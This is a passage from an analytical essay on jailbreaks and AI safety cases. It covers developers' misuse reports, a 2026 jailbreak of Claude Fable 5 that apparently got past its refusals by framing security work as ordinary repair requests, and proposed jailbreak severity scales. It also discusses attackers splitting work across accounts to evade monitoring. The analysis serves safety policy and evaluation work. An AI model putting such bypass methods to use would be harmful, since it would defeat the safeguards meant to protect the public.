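Developers' reports on the misuse they have caught are the best public evidence of what attackers do, and jailbreaks play a small part in them. OpenAI (2025) reported disrupting more than 40 networks since February 2024 and said that malicious users "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster", without gaining new offensive abilities from its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Anthropic's cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The only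 case involving Fable or Mythos models was distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model.

Many of these people did not need a jailbreak. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of accounts, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write social media comments and make cartoons about data centres and tariffs. Most of the requests would have looked harmless on their own. The model refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident, and when one group asked it to design a surveillance system, it gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it. The groups did get around one safeguard, OpenAI's ban on users in China, by using VPNs, which are ordinary services that hide a user's location.

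Refusals also seem to have limited some users who were more dangerous. IT Brew (2025) reported on accounts linked to Russian-speaking criminals who tried to use ChatGPT to develop tools for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. The models refused the requests that were clearly malicious. But a programmer can sometimes make requests that each have a plausible innocent purpose and combine the results into something harmful, without using a jailbreak.

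Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that cybercriminals and others continually look for ways around safeguards. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may also use different models at different points in an operation. An attacker refused by one model may find it easier to switch to an open-weight model than to spend days on a jailbreak.

The small number of jailbreaks in these reports is therefore weak evidence that safeguards hold. One would also expect few jailbreaks if attackers could do most of what they wanted with ordinary prompts, or if the most skilled attackers were saving their jailbreaks or using them without getting caught. The reports would be much more useful to a safety case if they included, for each banned account, whether its user had relied on a jailbreak and how long the account had been active before the company noticed. That length of time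 would measure D for real attackers, though only for those who were caught.

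## How serious a break must be: the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Before a developer can respond to a jailbreak in proportion, someone has to judge how serious it is. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed sharply about how serious a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was, and the model went offline worldwide for 18 days.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5, which shares the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described Fable 5 as a version of Mythos that would be blocked from carrying out cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic had promised less than a complete block. By its own account, it warned at launch that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak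 eventually. It aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to find, and to catch the rest through monitoring.

Within days, US officials learned that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws. The fullest public description comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, which helps organisations handle reports of software flaws. Anthropic had privately shown her the researchers' paper. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when asked for ordinary repairs. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit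 a flaw.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model, wherever they lived. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer, had set up a script to send Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. The script lost access at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived.

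Anthropic then tried the tasks from Amazon's report on less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. All eight models tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. Anthropic also trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called this a "fragile truce".

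### The case for the directive

The administration said the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner", according to CNAS. Officials reasoned that if researchers in the US could jailbreak Fable 5 within days, foreign adversaries could too, CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports.

Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model, so only its safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. An official who believed Anthropic's warnings about Mythos had good reason to worry about any hole in the safeguards, even before anyone knew how large it was. Amazon's examples showed what its researchers had tried, but the technique might have been able to do much more.

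The government could also argue that it had tried a milder course and that the ban was temporary, whereas nobody can undo a successful cyberattack. CNAS writes that the directive came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, as hoping that Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable would go "back into general release".

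This is a reasonable argument for acting fast, but an export control was a poor way to do it. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American criminals would have kept access, while the company's foreign engineers would have lost access to the model they needed to fix. The directive also covered Mythos 5, which trusted defenders were using and whose lighter safeguards nobody had complained about. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern.

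Some people who favour stricter oversight of AI objected too. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that such restrictions might sometimes be warranted, but only through a transparent, risk-based process. He questioned whether hostility to Anthropic had influenced the decision. Willison quotes an Axios story in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the solution might be an "attitude fix". If that was the government's view, the seriousness of the jailbreak was only part of the dispute.

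### The case against recall

Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It said that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt" new releases by all the leading developers. That argument is hard to dispute, since every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks. Fable 5 would have failed the standard on its first day, because its model card already disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken it.

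The institute's jailbreak looks more serious than Amazon's because it worked in long agentic tasks. But it seems not to have alarmed officials in Washington, which suggests that they were not ranking jailbreaks by severity.

Moussouris goes further than Anthropic and denies that the researchers bypassed anything. Defenders need a model that can repair flaws, explain the repairs and test them, and she argues that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. Dozens of security experts signed "Free Fable", an open letter calling for an end to the controls. According to CyberScoop, they pointed out that the government had not restricted OpenAI's Daybreak, which offered similar abilities.

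Moussouris says her colleagues had not read the paper, so their signatures are good evidence of what security professionals think such models can do, but not of what Amazon found. The letter also said that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, which contradicts Anthropic's own claims for Mythos 5. Anthropic's argument depends only on the narrower claim that Amazon's technique did not unlock whatever capabilities set Mythos apart.

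Anthropic says the technique exposed no Mythos-level capabilities, but the tests on weaker models support that claim less firmly than they seem to. The tests it describes cover only the flaws in Amazon's report, and they show that those flaws were easy to find, which is unsurprising when some were already public and the researchers had planted the others. How Fable 5 would do with the same technique on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find remains untested. An evaluator could collect, say, 100 flaws that Mythos 5 finds and Opus 4.8 misses, then use the technique on Fable 5. If Fable 5 found hardly any, Anthropic would be right. If it found most of them, the technique would have been a serious jailbreak that Amazon had tried only on easy problems.

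### Two different defeaters

The two sides were in effect defending or attacking different premises. The government acted as though the case for releasing Fable 5 rested on this one:

- Fable 5's safeguards stop the public from using its cyber abilities.

Any bypass is a defeater for that premise, as it was for line 3 of the toy safety case. Anthropic's case rested on a weaker premise:

- No jailbreak that attackers can readily find and use gives them cyber help they could not get from other available models.

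Only a jailbreak that unlocks the model's distinctive abilities defeats this one, and Amazon's examples did not.

A defender of the directive could reply that even a minor bypass is evidence that worse ones exist. That is true, but the evidence is weak if minor bypasses are common. Suppose an official starts with a 10% suspicion that the safeguards fail to protect Fable 5's distinctive abilities. If they do fail, someone is certain to report a narrow jailbreak within days. If they hold, someone is still 95% likely to report one. By Bayes' rule, such a report should raise the official's suspicion from 10% to

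(0.10 × 1) / (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 10.5%.

Now suppose the report shows Fable 5 finding a flaw that no other model can find. If such a report has a 50% chance of appearing when the safeguards fail and a 2% chance when they hold, the suspicion should rise to about 74%. These numbers are invented, but officials could have asked for this kind of evidence before acting on the first kind.

The reply is stronger if the bypass was surprisingly easy, because a safeguard that fails against an everyday request inspires less confidence than one that fails after weeks of expert work. But Anthropic meant Fable 5 to help with much everyday security work, so an ordinary request that succeeds may mean the classifiers are working as designed.

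### The safety margin and its cost

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, and its classifiers treat them differently.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other models miss | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
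| Benign | Debugging, repairing simple or known flaws | Allow, with some false alarms |

The blocked requests in the lower two rows are what Anthropic calls the safety margin. A larger margin lets fewer harmful requests through but annoys more innocent users. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic counts Amazon's technique among the minor jailbreaks, which reach only material inside this margin. That description fits the known flaws well but the exploit demonstration less well, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. However, the best way to test a repair is often to try the attack it should prevent, so the same script can be an exploit or a routine test, depending on who runs it and against what. A classifier usually doesn't have that information.

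The margin makes some answers worse for users. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's early figure that at least 95% of Fable sessions ran entirely on Fable's own responses, so Opus 4.8 took over at some point in up to 5%. According to SecurityBrief Asia, the handovers also cover biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model, so the share due to cybersecurity is below that total.

Nearly all of the users whose sessions are interrupted are probably innocent. If one session in 1,000 is malicious, 100,000 sessions would include 100 malicious ones, but the classifiers could interrupt as many as 5,000. At that rate, even if the classifiers caught every malicious session, 49 of every 50 interrupted sessions would belong to legitimate users, including security professionals whose work Anthropic blocks on purpose. Interrupted users still get an answer from Opus 4.8 and a notice that the switch has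 happened.

The classifier that Anthropic added in June made this problem worse by flagging more ordinary coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objected that the organisations that most need help would never qualify for Mythos and would now get a weaker model for defensive work. She also thought that other US developers would make their safeguards oversensitive to avoid export controls of their own.

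The benefit to the public is unclear. Tom's Hardware points out that the classifier targets the reported prompt and leaves the model's abilities unchanged. It detects the request and passes it to Opus 4.8, which, by Anthropic's tests, can find the same flaws and write the same exploit. For the examples in Amazon's report, the fix mainly changed which model answered. The fix improves security only if the technique would also have worked on harder flaws, the possibility that worried the government and that Anthropic played down.

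### Two ways to score a jailbreak

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, on which it was working with its Glasswing partners. It has five levels: none (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4). Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score is for output that matches a domain expert's or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
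- Breadth is the number of different targets and attack types for which the technique works. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, can score zero.

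The assessors add up the scores to get a provisional level. They may raise it, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it.

Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, so adding scores is like multiplying the underlying quantities, as with decibels. Anthropic needs its special rule that a zero for capability gain ends the scoring because adding a zero would not bring the total down to zero.

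A drawback of the addition is that secrecy can offset danger. A jailbreak with a very high capability gain ranks lower on the scale if only a trusted researcher is known to have it. But the developer can't know whether a criminal has found it too, so a low score for discoverability may only mean that nobody has seen the jailbreak in use.

CNAS had proposed its own four criteria on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Universality is how widely a break works, from a single prompt to many prompts across several domains. Depth is how far it holds, from one exchange to long agentic tasks. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting material is, and it is scored low if attackers can already get that material. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. Anthropic's draft has no criterion for depth, although depth greatly affected how long the institute took to break Fable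 5. CNAS gives no rule for combining the four judgements into a single level.

### Scoring the Amazon report

The scores below are rough, because Amazon's paper is not public.

| Criterion | Score | Reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain (Anthropic) | Zero | Weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit | Success on flaws that weaker models miss |
| Breadth (Anthropic) | Low | It worked on several flaws, but for one kind of task | Evidence that it works for other attacks |
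| Ease of weaponization (Anthropic) | Medium | The request needed no special skill, but people did several steps by hand | A record of the hours and retries |
| Discoverability (Anthropic) | High | Programmers make similar requests every day | Evidence that the details were hard to find |
| Universality (CNAS) | Low | It covered one kind of request in one domain | Evidence that it works for other requests |
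| Depth (CNAS) | Low | People, not the model, linked the steps | A version that works for a whole agentic task |
| Unlocks (CNAS) | Low | The same material was available elsewhere | Success on flaws that weaker models miss |
| Diffusion (CNAS) | High | Almost anyone could repeat it | Evidence that the manual steps needed experts |

On Anthropic's scale, the zero for capability gain makes the result level 0. CNAS's criteria give three low marks and one high one, which seems to call for a patch rather than a recall.

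Both results depend on the comparison with weaker models. If someone showed that the technique gave even a small advantage over other models, Anthropic's special rule would no longer apply, the high discoverability score would count, and the level could jump well above zero. The missing test on harder flaws would therefore be the most useful addition to the table.

### When a recall is worth its cost

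Neither proposal specifies how severe a jailbreak must be to justify recall. CNAS lists cutting off public access as the last of four measures, after patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly and restricting access to users with verified identities. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one in active use against power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. In June the two sides were arguing about what to do before anyone had confirmed the severity.

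A simple rule for that period is to keep the model offline as long as

p × H > B,

where p is the chance that the jailbreak unlocks something attackers can't get elsewhere, H is the extra harm per day if it does, and B is the model's value per day to its users, including defenders. Suppose H is $50 million and B is $5 million. The model should then stay offline while p is above 10%.

An official who had seen only Amazon's report on 12 June might reasonably have put p at 20%, making the expected harm $10 million a day and justifying a suspension. Once weaker models had reproduced the findings, the official might have lowered p to 2%. The expected harm would then be $1 million a day, and each further day offline would cost $4 million more than it saved. On these invented numbers, the government was right to suspend the model but should have ended the suspension sooner. Anthropic said on the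 evening of the directive that GPT-5.5 could match the findings, and CAISI could probably have checked this over the weekend.

A recall must also be better than milder options. Anthropic could have sent every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 until the tests were finished. That would have removed most of the danger if the classifiers detected the requests, and people who used Fable 5 for other work would have lost nothing. But the jailbreak had worked because a classifier missed a request, so a government that distrusted the classifiers might not have accepted that arrangement. A recall makes most sense when a jailbreak unlocks a model's distinctive abilities and evades the classifiers, and attackers could do serious damage before the developer finds a fix.

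A recall can be fast enough to matter for such a jailbreak. Willison's log suggests that Anthropic took less than five hours to shut down Fable 5, so a prompt order could have interrupted the eight-hour network intrusion in the earlier example.

### Who should do the scoring

Anthropic had an interest in a low score, since its newest product was offline. It also wrote the scale on which Amazon's technique scores zero. The rule that produces the zero is sensible, but someone without a stake in the result should decide whether it applies.

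The paper received little outside review in June. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read it, and she had read it because Anthropic sent it to her. She is well qualified, having helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws, and she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her. But a review by one expert whom the developer chose is not an independent assessment.

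CNAS would give the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency. They would take in reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test it on models from across the industry. Testing across models is the right way to measure capability gain, and a government body can do it without relying on the developer's choice of comparisons. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the directive, so its staff might find it awkward to report that the department had overreacted. In this case they apparently came close to doing so. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, though Anthropic is the only source for this.

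Anthropic has promised to notify the government quickly of "significant" jailbreaks and to share new safeguards for independent testing. It also opened a programme for researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. These steps are useful, but the company would still decide which jailbreaks were significant enough to pass on. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers across the industry lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies what they have found. A shared body that received reports directly could provide one, and would also see jailbreaks that developers thought too minor to mention.

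To test how much the scores depend on the scorer, Anthropic, CAISI and an outside laboratory could each score the same 20 jailbreaks without seeing the others' results. If they usually agreed to within one level, the choice of scorer would matter much less. If Anthropic's scores were consistently lower, governments would know how much to adjust them.

By December 2026 the industry had a proposal for a shared scale but no settled standard. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System that security teams use to rank software flaws. The proposed system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four. 0DIN also has a scoring system inspired by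 CVSS. *Jailbreak Evaluation* explains that 0DIN's system considers how widely a technique works across different models, a factor that Anthropic's draft leaves out.

The Frontier Model Forum's proposal does not solve the problem of self-interest, because AI developers support the Forum. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies also plan a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. The Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The company that reported the Fable 5 jailbreak and the company that disputed its importance are both members, which could help them agree on a scale. SpaceXAI is not a member, although its Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to break in FAR.AI's test.

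## Which safety claims remain defensible

A developer could use a shared scale to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Whether the jailbreak also undermines the case for releasing the model depends on what the developer has claimed. The table lists seven claims a developer could publish, ordered from the strongest assurance about the safeguards to none. X stands for a kind of misuse, such as breaking into company networks.

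| Claim | Evidence it needs | What defeats it | Is a release-day jailbreak enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model will not help anyone with X. | A guarantee covering every possible prompt, which nobody can give | One answer that helps with X | Yes, even a narrow one |
| 2. No universal jailbreak for X exists. | The same kind of guarantee | One universal jailbreak that gets past every layer | Only if it is universal |
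| 3. These testers found no universal jailbreak for X in this many hours. | Records of who tried, for how long and with what access | Proof that the records are wrong | No |
| 4. For most attackers, getting the model's help with X costs more than it is worth. | Measurements of break effort, and estimates of what attackers can spend and gain | A cheap method that others can reuse | Only if it is cheap, reusable and works for the whole task |
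| 5. We will close any jailbreak before its user can finish X. | Drills with jailbreaks that the monitoring team has not seen | An attacker who could finish first | No, but it starts the clock |
| 6. The public cannot use the model's most dangerous capabilities for X. | Attempts by skilled testers to reach them from an ordinary account | Any route by which the public can reach them | Only if it unlocks those capabilities |
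| 7. Even with no safeguards, the model adds little to what attackers can already do. | Tests of a version trained to comply, compared with other available tools | A large advantage over those tools | Only if it reveals abilities that the tests missed |

### Whether a jailbreak exists

The toy safety case failed because one of its premises was that the model would never help with X. Most jailbreak screenshots would not disprove a claim that no universal jailbreak exists, but a developer could not support that claim, because testers can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model built with deep learning.

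OpenAI reports that four private companies attacked Astra and found no jailbreak that met its criteria. To count, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies prohibit, and OpenAI then checked how much of its ability the model retained. Unlike ordinary customers, the testers could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked them.

No later jailbreak can make this statement false, because it describes something that has already happened. For the same reason, it supports a release only if real attackers are no better than the testers. It also omits the further jailbreaks that OpenAI found in its own searches, which got Astra to help develop exploits and which the company then added defences against. OpenAI could therefore have known of several jailbreaks before release even though the four companies failed. Without knowing how many hours those companies spent, nobody can calculate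 even the rough statistical bound that Anthropic's bounty allows.

### Cost, response and access

A claim that jailbreaking a model takes substantial effort survives most release-day jailbreaks, because showing that a jailbreak exists doesn't show that it takes little effort. The developer can use the uplift model to turn such a claim into an estimate of risk, but must also consider what attackers stand to gain, which can be a lot in cybercrime.

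FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak for the best-protected models in its test would cost at least $14,200. At that price, a criminal hoping for a $1 million ransom would break even if the jailbreak raised the chance of success by about 1.4 percentage points. If the criminal could reuse it against 100 companies, the cost would fall to $142 per company, and an increase of about 0.014 points would be enough. The claim that cost deters most attackers is much more convincing for an attacker with one target and little to gain. A developer that makes this claim should specify which attackers it is leaving out.

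The promise to close a jailbreak in time is plausible when the misuse is a laboratory project that lasts months, but very hard to keep when it is an intrusion that lasts hours.

A developer can withhold dangerous capabilities from the public by restricting who can use a model or by putting classifiers in front of those capabilities in a public model. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to vetted organisations, so no prompt to a public chatbot could reach it. An attacker would have needed to steal the model or someone's account. Fable 5 made the same underlying model as Mythos 5 available to the public, with classifiers in front of the dangerous capabilities. A jailbreak that gets past those classifiers also gets past the access limit, so a safety case shouldn't count them as independent protections.

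### A broken model that adds little

If a model would be acceptable with no safeguards, its developer doesn't have to worry about how quickly people jailbreak it. The developer can argue this with a relative form of the inability argument, in which the model may be able to help with something harmful as long as attackers could get nearly the same help elsewhere. The developer has to specify which attackers it means, which other tools it is comparing the model with, and the date of the comparison.

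OpenAI made this argument for gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. To make the model as dangerous as possible in biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cyberattacks, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises that involve breaking into a system to retrieve hidden text. The resulting model was still weaker than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had placed below its High threshold in both areas. It may have slightly increased the biological capabilities available from open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the state of the art among them.

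This is much better evidence than a record of failed jailbreaks, because a jailbreak can at most recover abilities the model already has, while Wallace and colleagues tried to add new ones.

The tests showed only what OpenAI's researchers could get out of gpt-oss with the methods of 2025. This limit matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because people will still have copies when better methods exist, and OpenAI can't withdraw those copies if the conclusion stops being true.

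Comparing each new model only with those already available can also let the total risk grow. Suppose ten developers release open-weight models one after another, each raising an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the last. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but after the tenth release the chance is about 2.6 times (1.1^10) what it was at the start. To prevent this, a developer could compare its model with those available on a fixed date as well as with the latest competitor.

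### What the novice trial can support

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a laboratory trial with 153 novices, which is the most direct evidence on whether AI helps beginners with practical biology. The tasks resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Only four participants with language models and five with just the internet completed the core tasks.

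A developer could cite this trial as evidence that even an unprotected chatbot gives novices little help, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A rough 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so language models might have made novices anywhere from a fifth as likely to nearly three times as likely to succeed.

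The results for individual tasks suggest a small benefit. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, including cell culture, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the data, Hong and colleagues estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Small advantages can compound over a long project. If an attacker had to complete three such tasks, and the advantage applied separately to each, the chance of completing all three would be about 2.7 times as high (1.4^3).

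Models have also improved since the trial. GPT-6 Astra scored 48% on questions about what went wrong in unpublished laboratory procedures, while a score of 36% would put a human expert at the 80th percentile. That doesn't prove Astra would help a novice in the lab, because the novices in 2025 also had models that did well on written tests. But a developer can't simply apply the trial's result to a model released more than a year later.

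OpenAI can still argue that Astra isn't capable enough to give experts much help in creating a new pathogen. Astra fell short of OpenAI's thresholds on all four prediction tasks based on laboratory data. On the task of predicting how mutations change a protein's activity, its best score was 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. For three of the four tasks, OpenAI also tested a version trained to be helpful without refusing, so those results don't depend on safeguards. The thresholds are less certain, since OpenAI chose them partly by surveying outside experts and says they are difficult to set. Still, a jailbreak of Astra's biological safeguards would mainly weaken the safety case concerning novices and leave this argument about experts intact.

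### Why the argument fails for Astra in cybersecurity

OpenAI could still make a partial argument from capability for GPT-5.6 in July 2026. It reported that in its tests the models could find flaws and build pieces of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves. OpenAI could no longer make that argument for Astra two months later, because it rates that model Critical. This rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

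In one test, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, standard research tools, and the source code of a widely used browser, then left it to work. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some security protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra needed less than 12 hours to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of a hardened operating system.

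Outside testers also found a large improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and devices, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This seems at odds with OpenAI's browser result. The results may differ because OpenAI let Astra work for dozens of hours with up to 64 subagents, which are additional AI workers it can direct.

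The UK's evaluators then tested Astra on Zero Energy, their hardest simulated company network, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards off, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest time as 5 hours 18 minutes, at an estimated computing cost of $50.

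That test doesn't show that Astra could break into every company, because the simulation had no security team watching and a setup error gave the model a head start. But to claim that an unprotected Astra adds little risk, OpenAI would have to show that attackers could already get similar results with other tools. The best evidence suggests they couldn't. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship until September, failed on the same network, and open-weight models were roughly six months behind closed ones.

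If that lag continues, open-weight models could match Astra around March 2027, and OpenAI might then be able to make the argument again.

### What carries the case for releasing Astra

OpenAI's case therefore has to rest on safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids releasing a model with High or Critical capability until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. In September OpenAI concluded that it had sufficiently minimized Astra's risks.

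OpenAI's published argument can hold even if some people can jailbreak Astra. It relies on jailbreaks taking considerable time and effort to find, on monitoring that catches people who misuse the model, and on reserving the most advanced cyber capabilities for vetted users. OpenAI adds that its safeguards must also cover harmful actions Astra takes by itself, which a separate system monitors.

The access limit makes a big difference to what people get when they ask openly. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration exploit with the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, the version for vetted defenders. For simulated attacks of the kind security teams run on their own systems, the rates were 7.4% and 76.9%. But the two versions are the same model with different settings, so a sufficiently good jailbreak would give ordinary users the higher rates.

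There is some evidence that such a jailbreak is hard to find. In OpenAI's tests, cyber jailbreaks reported for earlier models did not produce working exploits that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI also refuses more kinds of requests from accounts it considers high-risk and monitors more of their activity. This should help against attackers who reveal themselves while searching for a jailbreak.

The claim that OpenAI could respond in time looks weaker. If someone jailbroke GPT-6.2 Astra and it worked as fast as it did in its quickest run, OpenAI would have 5 hours and 18 minutes to stop the attack. Anthropic took 4 hours and 38 minutes to cut off Fable 5 after the government's order. At that pace, OpenAI would have to notice the attack within 40 minutes. OpenAI acknowledges that attackers can also divide a project among several accounts and products so that each step looks permissible.

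The release may have been justified, but outsiders can't tell from what OpenAI has published. OpenAI's leaders relied on an internal Safeguards Report, which the company keeps private partly because the details could help attackers. The public summary doesn't estimate how many hours a skilled attacker would need to bypass the safeguards or how much harm would follow.

A reusable method for getting complete, working exploits through an ordinary account would have seriously weakened the published argument, especially if OpenAI's monitoring had missed it. The argument would not have been refuted by a release-day screenshot of Astra explaining a hacking technique.

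### The toy safety case, rewritten

The imaginary chatbot's developer can improve on its first attempt by assuming from the start that people will jailbreak the chatbot. The numbers below come from the uplift model's worked example, in which the developer accepts at most 40 extra expected deaths a year and an attacker's project takes 12.5 weeks.

1. Claim: until 30 June 2027, the chatbot adds no more than 40 expected deaths a year.
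2. Assumption: someone will publish a universal jailbreak on release day, and other people will find more.
3. Premise: while the safeguards work, the chatbot adds at most 10 expected deaths a year. *(Evidence: monthly tests of break effort, plus expert estimates of the threat.)*
4. Premise: with no safeguards at all, it would add at most 90. *(Evidence: tests of a version trained to comply, plus the same estimates.)*
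5. Premise: working jailbreaks will be available on no more than 21 days in any period of 90. *(Evidence: drills using jailbreaks that the monitoring team has never seen.)*
6. Premise: attackers cannot save up their questions and get most of the help they need in those few days. *(Evidence: testers who try to do exactly that.)*
7. Argument: an attacker has easy access for at most three of the 12.5 weeks, so the extra deaths peak at about 10 + 80 × 3/12.5 ≈ 29 a year, which is below the limit.

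A release-day jailbreak no longer contradicts anything, because line 2 predicts it. The safety case depends mainly on what happens afterwards.

Line 5 counts the total days with a working jailbreak because an attacker gains as much from three jailbreaks that each last a week as from one that lasts three weeks. A developer could fix every jailbreak within seven days and still fail if a new one always appeared the next day. Secret jailbreaks also count, so the drills have to test detection as well as repair.

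The margin is smaller than it looks. The estimate of 29 assumes ten attempts a year, and with 14 it would be 41. Nobody knows the number of attempts well enough to say which is closer. A careful developer would look for a larger margin, perhaps by aiming for ten days of exposure instead of 21. The peak would then be about 19, and the claim would hold for up to 20 attempts a year.

The developer also commits in advance to what it will do if the premises start to fail:

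| Finding | Promised action |
|---|---|
| One jailbreak has worked for 14 days | Restrict the affected topics to vetted users until a fix passes testing |
| Jailbreaks have worked on 21 of the last 90 days | Withdraw the chatbot until new tests support line 5 |
| The monitoring team misses a test jailbreak for 14 days | Restrict the affected topics and repeat the drill |
| Testers get most of a project's answers in a few days | Withdraw the chatbot, because line 6 is false |
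| An update makes the chatbot more capable | Repeat the tests before releasing the update |
| The expiry date arrives without a new safety case | Withdraw the chatbot |

The expiry date matters because the evidence becomes outdated even if nobody finds a mistake in it. Attackers learn new methods, and a new laboratory tool might make the chatbot's advice more useful. The date requires the developer to show that the case still holds, so that nobody else has to prove it has failed.

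This version covers only slow projects. A network intrusion that takes five hours would be over before any of the triggers applied, and line 6 would be false for it. A model like Astra would need a separate case for cyberattacks, based on blocking during the attack or on keeping the capability from the public. An open-weight model couldn't use the rewritten case, since its developer can't withdraw the model as the case promises.

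A company can withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic showed with Fable 5, but doing so is expensive, and the company will be tempted to reinterpret its withdrawal triggers when one is about to apply. Publishing the triggers before release would make that harder.

### What the law requires

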